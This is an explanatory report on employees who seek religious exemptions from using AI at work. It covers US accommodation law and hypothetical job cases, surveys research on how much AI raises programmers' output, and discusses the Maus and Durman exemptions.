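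The simplest alternative is for the company to assess her on the software she delivers rather than on how much she uses the assistant. It could also let her swap tasks with a willing colleague, so that she investigates faults and designs new features while the colleague uses AI to convert thousands of lines of old code. If neither worked, it could look for a place for her on a team that uses AI less.

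#### A programmer who builds AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A programmer who builds agents has to run them constantly to test them. If her religion forbids her to use language models, her employer can't excuse her from using them without taking away most of her job.

The company could prove this fairly easily from her job description and a record of her normal week's work. Whittney Barth of Emory told Bloomberg Government that engineers may be harder to accommodate than workers who use AI only tangentially, and that is most clearly true of this kind of engineer. A new scoring system would not help her, but swapping tasks might, if the product needs enough conventional work, such as billing and user accounts, to fill a full-time post.

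The company has to consider a transfer if it can't accommodate Maus in her current position without undue hardship, according to the Georgia Department of Administrative Services' *Job Duty/Transfer Accommodation* (2025), an extract from the EEOC's manual. It should look first for another position at the same level, and offer a lower-paid one only if no equivalent is available or moving her there would also cause undue hardship. The manual gives the example of an electrical lineman who must be on call for emergencies but can't be on call on his Sabbath.

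A large software company would therefore have to look for a suitable vacancy before dismissing her. A start-up that makes only AI agents may not have one, in which case it could refuse to accommodate her.

It is less clear how much help the company must give with a transfer. Sheppard Pratt only invited Hall to apply for remote jobs, and the Fourth Circuit counted that in its favour, whereas the Ninth Circuit dismissed Washington's reassignment process as a token gesture. The cases differ because Sheppard Pratt had already proved that keeping Hall in her post unvaccinated would be an undue hardship, while the Washington department had persuaded the trial judge that the process was itself an accommodation. An employer that has found a suitable vacancy would be safer offering it to the programmer than just inviting her to apply.

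#### A support worker whose whole queue runs through AI

In some customer support centres, an AI system could receive every message, decide how urgent it is, draft a reply and pass both to a worker for approval. A worker who refused to use the system would have nothing to do unless the company found her another source of work.

If she objects only to sending machine-drafted replies, the company may be able to hide the drafts and let her write her own. She would probably answer fewer messages, so the company would also have to lower her hourly target. That would cost it some money, but a centre with hundreds of workers could probably afford it.

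If she objects to handling any message that AI has sorted, she needs work that doesn't pass through the AI. She could answer telephone calls or letters, if the company still receives enough of them. A colleague could also sort messages by hand and pass them to her, but sorting the whole queue for one person might take up much of the colleague's day.

The EEOC illustrates the limits of such arrangements with the example of Neil, a pharmacist whose religion forbids him to help supply contraceptives. His employer, a large chain with more than one pharmacist on duty, can let him signal discreetly to a colleague, who then serves the customer. But it doesn't have to let him leave callers on hold indefinitely because he refuses even to transfer them. Similarly, the support worker could ask to pass certain messages on, but not to leave customers without a reply.

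The company's case would be strongest if all its customers contacted it through the AI system and it had to build a second system for one employee. To prove this, it could get a quote from its software supplier and estimate how many extra staff it would need and how much longer customers would wait. Even then, if it had a vacancy in a department that did not use the system, it would have to consider moving her there.

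The worker might object instead to a part of the system that monitors her and helps decide whether she keeps her job. Solowey and colleagues note that California law lets employees opt out of such tools in certain circumstances. Where the law applies, an employer could hardly claim that allowing her to opt out is an undue hardship, since it is already required to do so.

#### An administrator whom managers only encourage to use AI

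In the last case, an administrator arranges meetings and writes letters. Her managers recommend a chatbot, but she can ignore it without consequences, so she may not need an accommodation.

That changes if her manager starts giving her a low mark for "adopting AI" in her annual review. She would then have something to be excused from, and the employer would find a refusal very hard to defend. It has already run the office with staff who were free not to use the chatbot, so it would have to explain why another year of that would be a substantial cost. Solowey and colleagues discuss a marketing representative in a department that encourages AI, and think the company could probably let her produce her materials in other ways.

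The employer could leave the AI item out of her review or replace it with a measure such as how quickly she sends letters. If she has one duty that requires AI, such as circulating automatic summaries of meetings, a colleague could take it over in exchange for another task. Transferring her would be excessive, since she can do her job where she is.

### An exemption that stops being reasonable

Michael Steinberg told Bloomberg Government that an accommodation may be reasonable today but not in a year. The article he later wrote with Solowey gives the interval as six months. An accommodation could stop being reasonable if the employer drops the manual version of a process or signs a client who insists on AI. The payroll programmer's colleagues may also begin to supervise agents that rewrite large parts of the program overnight, and the agents may replace code she is still repairing by hand.

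Maus could object that the company brought this hardship on itself. Groff could have made the same objection, because his job involved little Sunday work until the Postal Service made a deal with Amazon. The Supreme Court did not suggest that the Postal Service had to give up the deal, and it left open whether the Postal Service could still win. An employer can presumably also reorganise its work around AI, but it must then accommodate religious employees as far as it can without undue hardship.

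The hardship that justifies a refusal can also end. According to First Liberty, the legal group that represented the Snohomish firefighters, their department brought them back, still unvaccinated, eight months after removing them and had no operational difficulties. This did not help them in court, because the Ninth Circuit considered only the hardship the department faced in October 2021. But the EEOC regards accommodation as a continuing obligation. An employer that refuses a support worker's request in March should therefore reconsider it if, in September, its supplier adds a way to switch off the AI.

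Under the EEOC's manual, an employer can end an accommodation that "subsequently poses an undue hardship". National Law Review reports that the agency also recommends discussing any concerns with the employee first. Solowey and colleagues recommend a written right to revisit an exemption, with a timetable for doing so. The employee then knows what to expect, but the employer must still meet the same legal standard.

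National Law Review's *The EEOC Is Not Losing Its Religion* describes two recent EEOC lawsuits, both still unproven, against employers accused of withdrawing religious accommodations. In one, the EEOC alleges that a group of car dealerships approved an employee's request for Saturdays off, withdrew its approval because the arrangement seemed "unfair" to others, and fired him when he objected. In the other, it alleges that a carmaker stopped accommodating an employee's Sabbath when it introduced compulsory Saturday work, and disciplined him instead of discussing alternatives. On the EEOC's account, only the carmaker could point to a change in its business.

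If Maus's employer reviewed her exemption next year, it would need to identify what had changed since May 2026, such as a new way of building software or a new promise to a client. It would have to compare her recent work with similar work by colleagues who use AI, and show that any difference was costing the business a substantial amount. It would also have to explain why changing her tasks or moving her to another team would not solve the problem. A new chief executive's enthusiasm for AI would not prove any of this. The employer would have trouble proving any hardship if its records showed that Maus usually keeps pace with colleagues who use AI, as she says she did on one recent task.

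## Does a programmer who works without AI cost the employer more?

Maus told Business Insider that she had recently written a piece of code by hand about as fast as a colleague who used AI for the same task. According to YourTango, she concluded that AI was no "game changer". If all her work went like that, her employer would lose nothing by excusing her from using AI. By late 2026, however, most programmers probably got more done with AI than without it. The gain varies a lot with the code they work on, and using AI can create extra work for the colleagues who review the results.

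### One task and two programmers

Maus's example is evidence against any claim by her employer that nobody at the company can keep up without AI, because she did so at least once. But it doesn't show that AI made no difference, because two different people did the work. If Maus is the better programmer, she might have finished in half the time with an AI assistant. To measure the difference AI makes, her employer would need to compare her own work with and without it.

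The time AI saves also depends on the task. It saves little on a three-line fix in code the programmer knows well, but a lot on converting hundreds of files to a new format. The published accounts don't describe Maus's task. People also tend to remember the comparisons that supported their view.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. Her colleague may have handed the job to an AI agent, worked on something else for an hour and come back to check the result. Both would then have taken an afternoon, but the colleague would have finished two jobs. The accounts omit how well the two versions worked and how long other people spent reviewing them.

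### METR's two experiments

A better test randomly assigns which tasks the same people do with AI and which they do without it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). Fortune reports that the developers had expected AI to speed them up, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that they still thought afterward that it had. The same paper describes a larger trial at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company, in which 4,867 developers gained 26% on average. Most of that gain went to junior staff.

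The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now more than eighteen months old, though people who dislike AI coding tools still cite it. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new recruits, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

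METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although METR offered $50 an hour and let them choose their own tasks. It had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and thinks the lower rate also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI.

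The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gains are probably larger than its estimates. These tasks matter to Maus's employer because a developer in the experiment could leave out the 20-hour job, but an exempt engineer has to spend the 20 hours if her manager assigns it to her. The exemption costs much less if the manager gives the job to a colleague who uses AI and gives her other work.

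### What companies' own records show

Field studies avoid the problem of volunteers who refuse to work without AI, but the engineers in them choose how much AI to use. Most measure output by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers at Microsoft after the company made two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, more widely available. It compared engineers who were using an agent in the second week of January 2026 with engineers who never used either. By the end of April, the users had merged about 24% more pull requests than expected from the comparison (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain didn't clearly fade over the four months.

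The same engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used it on five or more days. Murphy-Hill and her co-authors acknowledge that some of the increase may reflect easier work in the weeks of heavy use. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

The 24% figure may understate what Maus gives up. Microsoft's engineers had access to an AI assistant in their code editors for several years before the study, so it measured what agents added to that assistant. An engineer who uses no AI forgoes both the assistant and the agents.

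The largest gain comes from a business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, the paper attributes a gain of about 46% to AI at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He, Agarwal and colleagues think those methods miss a gain that grows with practice.

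In this study, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. A programmer who maintains ten-year-old payroll software may therefore lose much less output by working without AI than one who starts new products. The developers also gained more the longer they used AI, so an exemption could cost the employer more in its ninth month than in its first.

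*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link between AI use and output at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The study tracked 404 engineers for five weeks last summer, counting each one's commits (saved sets of code changes) and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill use). Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual.

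That finding concerns the effect of using more AI, so it doesn't measure the cost to an employer of a programmer who uses none. But the records include 178 engineers who made no recorded use of the agents. In the weeks before the study, they made slightly more commits than the users did, with a median of 65 against 52, though the difference could be due to chance. They may have used chatbots that the company didn't track, so they may not have avoided AI entirely, as Maus does. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that engineers who avoid agents are slower.

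In a survey of JetBrains staff, technical staff who used the agents reported saving a median of 10 hours a week, or a quarter of a 40-hour week. Those who used the agents only for coding reported saving three hours. The rest also used them for research, planning and analysis, which an exempt engineer would also have to do without AI. These savings are self-reported, and METR's developers misjudged their own speed, so a court should treat the figures with caution.

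### Quality and review

An engineer who produces twice as many pull requests gives her colleagues twice as many to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Managers coped mostly by letting software do the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

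The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers reversed stayed stable, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to change later.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, however, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which examined 26,283 merged pull requests, found that on several measures of quality and upkeep the agents differed more from one another than from human programmers. It is therefore hard to say in general whether hand-written code is better, and an employer would have to look at the tool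 its own engineers use.

These costs should reduce the loss an employer can claim from granting an exemption. At JetBrains, 55% of respondents said they had handled colleagues' work that they suspected AI had produced, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads did so more often. An engineer who writes less code but understands all of it may save her reviewers some of that time.

She may also add to her coworkers' work, depending on what her belief forbids. AI wrote about 90% of pull requests at the company in He's study by April 2026. If one member of a five-person team there refused to review AI-written code, she could review only about 10% of pull requests. The other four would each have about a quarter more to review.

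### What agents could do by late 2026

All the studies above ended by the summer of 2026, and agents have improved since. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, they can now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues, partly from figures OpenAI has published about its own staff, that agents manage much shorter tasks in real workplaces than in benchmark tests.

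OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

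Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The rates below come from OpenAI's report and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's training | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
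| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An engineer who works without AI gives up an assistant that fails three times in four when it writes the last kind of code alone, but usually succeeds at watching over long automated processes. If her job is watching over those processes, she also can't match a colleague who runs several agents at once. Infobae reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more at peak times.

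OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would trade to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Anyone who makes that trade must believe that agents raise the remaining colleagues' output by at least two-thirds. But few employers would pay for agents on the scale that these researchers use them. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or roughly $550,000 over a working year, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth a day.

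Google DeepMind's experience shows why AI can write most of a company's code without making the company much faster. In its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, the company said AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, according to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Yet the company found no significant overall speedup in its AI research. About 88% of code changes still needed some human work, and people chose the directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong. The finding rested partly on a survey of 12 senior staff.

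METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But progress in AI research is a poor guide to the output of one engineer at an entertainment company.

### What an exemption costs: an illustration

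Suppose an engineer costs her employer $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads. Her colleagues cost the same, but each also uses $10,000 worth of AI tools a year. That is close to the rate He and colleagues recorded in April 2026, when the average developer used $856 worth of one tool in a month. The other figures in the example are invented.

If AI raises output by 20%, a programmer who works without it completes 100 units of work for every 120 a colleague completes, which is one-sixth less. An engineer who uses AI costs $210,000 in all, so the company can make up the difference with one-sixth of another engineer for $35,000. It saves the $10,000 it would have spent on her tools, so the exemption costs it $25,000. If AI doubles output, she does half as much as a colleague, and the company needs half of another engineer.

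| | No gain from AI | 20% gain | 100% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her output compared with a colleague's | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Cost of making up the difference | $0 | $35,000 | $105,000 |
| Tools saved | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Net cost of the exemption** | **$10,000 saved** | **$25,000** | **$95,000** |
| Share of a five-person team's annual cost ($1.05 million) | 1% saved | 2.4% | 9% |
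| Share of a firm's annual cost ($500 million) | 0.002% saved | 0.005% | 0.019% |

The company breaks even if AI raises output by 5%, because the tools' price is 5% of her cost to the company. The exemption would cost about $31,000 with Microsoft's 24% gain, about $56,000 with the 46% from He's study, and $12,500 with the 12% for older code. All three figures treat a merged pull request as a unit of useful work, which overstates AI's benefit if the extra ones need more checking.

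The answer can depend on how much the employer spends on AI tools. In July 2025, developers in the study by He used only $42 worth of AI a month. At about that level of spending, if AI made a $200,000 engineer 20% more productive, exempting her would cost about $33,000. If she would otherwise use as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, it would have to make her nearly four times as productive before exempting her cost the employer anything.

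The employer also has to measure the gain across her whole job, because using the speed-up on coding tasks alone would overstate its loss. If AI doubles her coding speed but coding is only half of her work, she finishes the same work in three-quarters of the time, a gain of 33%. The net cost of excusing her is then $42,500 instead of $95,000.

### Her team or the whole firm?

In the table, if output doubles, the exemption costs 9% of the team's budget but only about 0.02% of the firm's. A judge might call that cost substantial when comparing it with the team's budget, but probably not when comparing it with the firm's.

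The wording of *Groff* favours comparing the cost with the whole firm's finances rather than the team's, because it refers to the employer's "particular business". A company with costs of $500 million can't easily argue that $95,000 is too much because one manager of a five-person team has a tight budget. A start-up with only those five people might not be able to afford it, since the team is the whole business.

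A large employer could still argue that the accommodation causes undue hardship. Under *Groff*, courts must also consider an accommodation's practical effect, which may not show in a percentage of total costs. If the engineer is the only person who understands a payment system, her delays could hold up a product worth far more than her salary. Groff himself worked at a small station of the Postal Service, one of the largest employers in the country, and the justices didn't say that its size settled the case.

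The wording also does not require a judge to compare the cost only with the firm's whole budget. Applied strictly, that method would let a company as large as Walmart refuse almost no single request, however wasteful. Courts have accepted fairly modest costs as grounds for refusal by smaller employers. The New York school district that refused to let its psychologist work remotely relied on a replacement's salary of $68,030. The $95,000 in the example is higher, but the employer is probably larger.

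The number of requests could matter more than the cost of any one of them. The Fourth Circuit considers the cost of accommodating everyone in a similar position, so an employer in North Carolina with 50 objectors could cite 50 times $95,000, or $4.75 million, which is almost 1% of the example firm's costs. If it had one objector and no sign of others, it could cite only $95,000.

The employer must also prove which column of the table its engineer belongs in. Showing that she uses no tokens would not be enough, since Agarwal and colleagues found that token use is a poor indicator of an engineer's output. A count of pull requests would be better but could mislead if hers are larger or need fewer repairs. If she used AI before her exemption, the company could compare her work before and after it, on similar tasks and over several months, and include the hours her colleagues spent on review.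 If she never used AI, it would need to compare her with colleagues who have similar jobs and experience.

Maus's employer might find it harder to prove hardship than a critic of her exemption would expect. Her one task is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, but the employer has the burden of proof and has published no figures. Bloomberg Government suggested in April that hardship may become easier to prove as AI spreads to more tasks. By the autumn, AI agents had improved enough that 20% seemed a cautious estimate of the gain for many kinds of new code, but in a large company even a 100% gain leaves the employer with the problem in the table's last row.

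## Who else has been excused from using AI, and on what terms?

David Durman, a 45-year-old research administrator at the University of Kentucky, is the only other worker the press has named as having a religious exemption from AI. He edits researchers' grant applications and checks that they follow the rules. Durman is a humanist, so his beliefs don't involve a god. In September 2026, the university excused him from using AI, although it had never required him to.

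### A request made in advance

The University of Kentucky has been promoting AI in teaching, research, healthcare and administration. By June its training hub had connected more than 2,000 employees with ways to learn about AI, Mollman reports. Osmonbekov, who interviewed Durman for Fortune, describes "mounting suggestions" from his colleagues and managers about how to use the tools.

Accounts differ on how hard the university pushed AI use. *A Win for the Human(ist)s* (Yona, 2026) says the university asked Durman's department to start using AI in its daily work, while *U of Kentucky Says Humanist Admin Exempt From AI* (Palmer, 2026) mentions a "requirement". Durman said in a radio interview that nobody was asking or ordering him to build AI into his work (WVXU, *Why a University of Kentucky administrator sought one of the first religious*, 2026). His account is the most reliable, since an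 order would have strengthened his case and he had no reason to deny one.

He asked early so he would not "appear disingenuous after the fact" if AI became mandatory. This was shrewd, because the EEOC treats suspicious timing as one reason to doubt a request.

Asking early also has a legal drawback. Durman's job required nothing that conflicted with his belief, so the university could probably have told him to ask again if it ever ordered him to use AI. Its approval is weak evidence of what the law would require of a reluctant employer.

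Durman had read about Erin Maus's exemption and cites her as an inspiration. He had also read parts of the Pope's encyclical, but told Osmonbekov that it hadn't necessarily influenced him. In late August he approached the American Humanist Association (AHA), a nonprofit whose staff attorney Alexandria Huiskens helped him prepare the request.

In mid-September they met the university's Office of Equal Opportunity and discussed whether his views were sincere. The office approved the request on 25 September after finding that it would not unduly burden his department. Durman had expected more bureaucracy.

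### Durman's reasons

Durman's main argument is that delegating thought to AI weakens a person's capacity for moral judgment. As a humanist, he believes he must promote human well-being and take responsibility for how he does it. He therefore needs to control his own faculties and reach his own moral conclusions. He thinks people develop this ability by working through ordinary situations, including those at work. He told Religion News Service, in a remark that Palmer quotes, that letting AI do that thinking is "undercutting my ability to be a moral actor".

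A sceptic might reply that much of a research administrator's work, such as checking the margins of a budget form, has little to do with morality and doesn't make anyone a better person. Durman's argument is more convincing for the parts of his job that call for judgement, such as deciding whether an application breaks a funder's rules. But he applies it to easy work too, and he could say that people form the habit of thinking for themselves in small matters.

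People also delegate thinking all the time. An administrator may ask a colleague to read a difficult contract and then rely on her opinion. Durman could answer that the colleague is also a moral agent and, unlike a chatbot, can be responsible for her advice.

He does not object to all automation. Mollman reports that he distinguishes autocorrect from generative AI because the latter can involve "the offloading of cognitive ability" and decision-making. Autocorrect usually fixes the spelling of a word the writer has already chosen, while a chatbot can determine the wording, the order of the argument and what is left out.

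Some cases fall in between, such as a button that rewrites a clumsy sentence. Under *Thomas*, the steelworker's case, Durman may decide for himself whether using that button crosses his line. His habits are consistent with that line. He turns off the AI features he can in Microsoft and Adobe software, tries to ignore those he can't remove, and disables Gemini, Google's AI, in his searches.

Durman also objects to AI because of its effects, citing its environmental harm, its "interference with people's ability to earn a living" and its "theft of human creativity", according to Higher Ed Dive. These reasons resemble Maus's published ones and have the same weakness under *Detwiler*. His argument about moral agency is safer because it doesn't depend on AI's effects.

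### What the university agreed to

The university excused Durman from personally using AI to complete his work. Its approval, as Religion News Service reported it and Mollman relays, says that he may still have to do three things:

- attend meetings that involve AI
- work with colleagues who use AI
- submit material through sites that use AI

Yona names Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude among the tools Durman did not want to use. The arrangement doesn't restrict anyone else's use of them, and Durman told Osmonbekov that he wasn't trying to affect other people's work.

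The university therefore excused Durman from using AI himself, but not from contact with other people's use of it. This exemption is easy to grant because no colleague has to change how she works. It also fits his main objection, since he can still take his own notes and make up his own mind when a colleague's software summarises a meeting. Someone who objected to AI because of its environmental damage might find these terms harder to accept, since the meeting software uses electricity no matter who switches it on.

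The published terms leave some practical questions open. If a researcher drafts a grant application with AI and sends it to Durman for editing, he presumably has to edit it, since he must work with colleagues who use AI, but he can do so without AI. It is less clear whether he would have to attend training on tools he will never use, or what would happen if a federal agency required applicants to process their documents with AI.

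The university's spokesman, Jay Blanton, said it may review accommodations as technology and job responsibilities change, "to ensure they remain reasonable and workable". The terms Durman agreed cover his current job, and he may have to argue for them again if AI becomes compulsory in his office.

### What the headlines got wrong

Maus received her exemption four months before Durman, so his was not the first. However, TechSpot's *A University of Kentucky employee asked to be exempted from using AI* (2026) says that he "might be the first employee" to get one. Tom's Hardware's *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work* makes a similar claim and wrongly describes AI use as "mandatory". The article quotes Huiskens, who called it only the first case of its kind for the AHA and for humanism.

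A university office approved an employee's request for an exemption. TechRadar's *Humanist wins ‘first of its kind’ religious exemption from using AI* calls the decision a "civil rights ruling", but no judge or government agency ruled on the request, and Yona notes that nobody filed anything in court.

### Is humanism a religion?

In US law, humanism often counts as a religion, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question. The usual starting point is *Torcaso v. Watkins* (1961), in which Maryland had refused to let Roy Torcaso become a notary public because he would not declare a belief in God. The Court ruled for him unanimously, and in a footnote it listed "Secular Humanism" among religions that do not teach a belief in God. The footnote was an aside, since Torcaso would have won whatever the Court called his views.

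Judges have read the footnote differently. In *Kalka v. Hawk* (2000), a federal prisoner wanted to form a humanist group. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. said that *Torcaso* did not make every form of humanism a religion, and it ruled for the prison officials without deciding whether his form was one. In 2014 a trial judge in Oregon held that secular humanism is a religion under the First Amendment's ban on an official religion. The same year, the Seventh Circuit held that Indiana could not let clergy solemnise marriages while denying that power to humanist celebrants.

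In a recent Texas case that could have gone badly for humanists, the Center for Inquiry, a secular humanist group, challenged a state law on who may conduct weddings. The trial judge decided that the group could not be a religion because its members do not believe in God. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in April 2026 but did not rule on whether humanism is a religion, according to Interfaith Alliance's *The Critical Need for Humanist Inclusion* (2026). Interfaith Alliance, an advocacy group, and the AHA had jointly filed a brief against the trial judge's reasoning. The dispute was complicated because the Center for Inquiry does not consider its own humanism a religion.

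Durman may not need an answer to this question, because Title VII protects moral beliefs held with the strength of traditional religious views. Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, told Bloomberg Government that the law also protects people who have no religion. Atheists have won cases after employers made them take part in prayers. Their position was simpler than Durman's, because they objected to taking part in somebody else's religion, while he has to show that his own beliefs forbid a secular task.

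Durman can cite some humanist texts in his support. Interfaith Alliance says humanism has no single accepted dogma, but humanists have published three manifestos and hold ceremonies for events such as weddings. The AHA also promotes ten commitments, including critical thinking. Yona quotes the AHA's explanation of that commitment, which includes "asking questions and thinking for myself" and describes critical thinking as a skill that grows with practice. Durman's argument is close to this commitment, closer than Maus's is to Unitarian Universalist values.

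Humanists do not have to take that step. The AHA accepts that people with similar values may reach other conclusions, according to *זה מנוגד לאמונה שלי*, an article on the Israeli site Ynet. In a 2025 declaration, humanist organisations acknowledged AI's possible benefits but insisted that people keep judgement and responsibility. As with Maus, the lack of a shared rule against AI does little to weaken his legal claim.

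Durman's university has won a case against an employee who failed to show that her objection was religious. Laurie DeVore, a department manager, refused to get a Covid-19 vaccine or take regular tests, as the university required, and proposed that she work remotely or that it hire another person. In *DeVore v. University of Kentucky Board of Trustees* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky found that her objection did not rest on a religious belief, and that the university could not have accommodated it anyway. Elletson (2024) reports in *U. Of Kentucky Axes Religious Challenge To COVID Vax Policy* that the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, agreed in 2024 that she lacked proof of her beliefs.

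A Kentucky judge would therefore have wanted evidence from Durman too. He could offer about 30 years as a humanist and a stated link between his beliefs and his refusal. An opponent would point out that he came to humanism by reading philosophers, and that Title VII doesn't protect social philosophies. The university had much less reason to fight him than to fight DeVore, because he was asking to keep working as he already did.

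### Maus and Durman compared

| | Erin Maus | David Durman |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Large private tech-entertainment company, not named | University of Kentucky, a public university |
| Job | Software engineer | Research administrator |
| Belief | Unitarian Universalism | Humanism |
| Reported reasons | Environmental and ethical concerns; the worth of every person | Keeping his own judgement and moral responsibility; also jobs, the environment and creative work |
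| Pressure to use AI | Not known | Encouragement but no requirement |
| Help with the request | Employment lawyer and minister | AHA attorney |
| Asked | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| Approved | Mid-May 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Known terms | May avoid using AI; writes and reviews her code by hand | Need not use AI himself, but must accept contact with other people's use; the university may review the arrangement |

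Maus's employer probably loses more from her exemption than Durman's does from his, because coding is one of the tasks AI helps with most. Durman works with a lot of text, which AI can also draft and check, but nobody has published a measurement of what his department loses.

The type of employer also matters, because a public university has to respect the First Amendment as well as Title VII, and the First Amendment does not bind a private business like Maus's company. An administrator who refused Durman because he did not believe in God could have exposed the university to a constitutional claim.

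Durman and Maus both called their employers progressive and prepared their requests with professional help. Their two successes are therefore a poor guide to how a company that strongly wants everyone to use AI would respond to a hurried email.

### Requests that have not become public

Lawyers report other requests but do not identify the people who made them. National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026) said in April that some employers were receiving such requests, and Stinson wrote in June that employees had begun to cite ethical and environmental concerns linked to their faith. The most specific example is the film-maker whose employer consulted Nancy Delogu, but the employer's decision is not public.

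No case of an employer refusing such an exemption has become public either. In November the law firm Squire Patton Boggs wrote in National Law Review that the trend had not yet reached the courts. No lawsuit over a religious refusal to use AI had become public by early December.

The lack of court cases may mean that employers are agreeing to most requests, but the legal timetable would also explain it. Before suing under Title VII, an employee has to file a complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC. She normally has to give the agency 180 days before she can insist on permission to sue. If an employer refused her request in May 2026 and she filed a charge in June, she might not reach court until December. Other employees may have accepted a refusal or found another job.

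The next person to ask for an exemption could have a clearer religious rule to cite than Maus or Durman. Ynet reports that ultra-Orthodox rabbis in New York signed a declaration in 2023 that banned AI and warned that it enables heresy. An employee who follows those rabbis could use the declaration to show that their refusal is religious. Tzohar, an organisation of rabbis in Israel, took a milder view in 2025, allowing AI for Torah study and research but not as the authority for rulings on religious law.

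#### What the EEOC's figures show

The EEOC recorded 2,111 charges of religious discrimination in the 2021 fiscal year, 13,814 in 2022 and 4,341 in 2023, according to its annual statistics. Disputes over Covid-19 vaccines caused most of the jump in 2022. The 2023 total was still about twice that of 2021.

These numbers can't show how many disputes concern AI. The EEOC classifies a charge by its legal ground, such as religion, and by what the employer allegedly did, such as dismissing someone or refusing an accommodation. It has no category for the tool or task the employee objected to, and Title VII forbids it to publish individual charges. The three years also predate the requests that lawyers began reporting in 2026.

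Even perfect figures on charges would not include Maus and Durman, who had nothing to complain about. Somebody would have to survey employers to count requests.

### What refusing AI may cost the employee

An employee who is excused from using AI can keep her job and still fall behind in her career. Carina Cortez, the chief people officer at the software company Cornerstone, warned that people who avoid AI now could be at a disadvantage once more jobs depend on it, according to YourTango. Osmonbekov cites a 2026 American Psychological Association survey in which 37% of workers worried about falling behind their colleagues if they did not use AI.

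Durman thinks people who rely on AI lose practice at thinking, so he may see himself as protecting the more important skill. Even if he is right, the next job he applies for could ask for two years' experience with AI tools. Title VII would not oblige an employer to ignore a qualification that the work really requires.

Performance reviews are a more immediate problem. Suppose an insurance company excuses a claims handler from using AI but still bases a tenth of her annual score on "use of AI". She would lose marks every year for doing what the company had allowed, and perhaps a bonus or a promotion. *The Mark of the Bot* expects some employees to ask their employers to disregard their avoidance of AI when measuring performance. An employee should raise this when she requests an exemption, because the exemption may not mention her score.

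She has some legal protection if the company penalises her. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a discriminatory transfer must show some harm to the terms of her job, but the harm need not be significant. Lower pay because of a religious practice would easily meet that standard. A low mark for finishing fewer claims is harder to challenge if the company applies the same target to everyone. She would then have to argue that a lower target was part of a reasonable accommodation.

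Title VII also bans retaliation, which means punishing someone for opposing discrimination or taking part in a complaint about it. The EEOC's enforcement plan of June 2026 lists retaliation connected with religious rights among its chair's priorities, according to FordHarrison. The agency considers the request for a religious accommodation itself protected, so in its view a manager may not demote an engineer for asking to work without AI.

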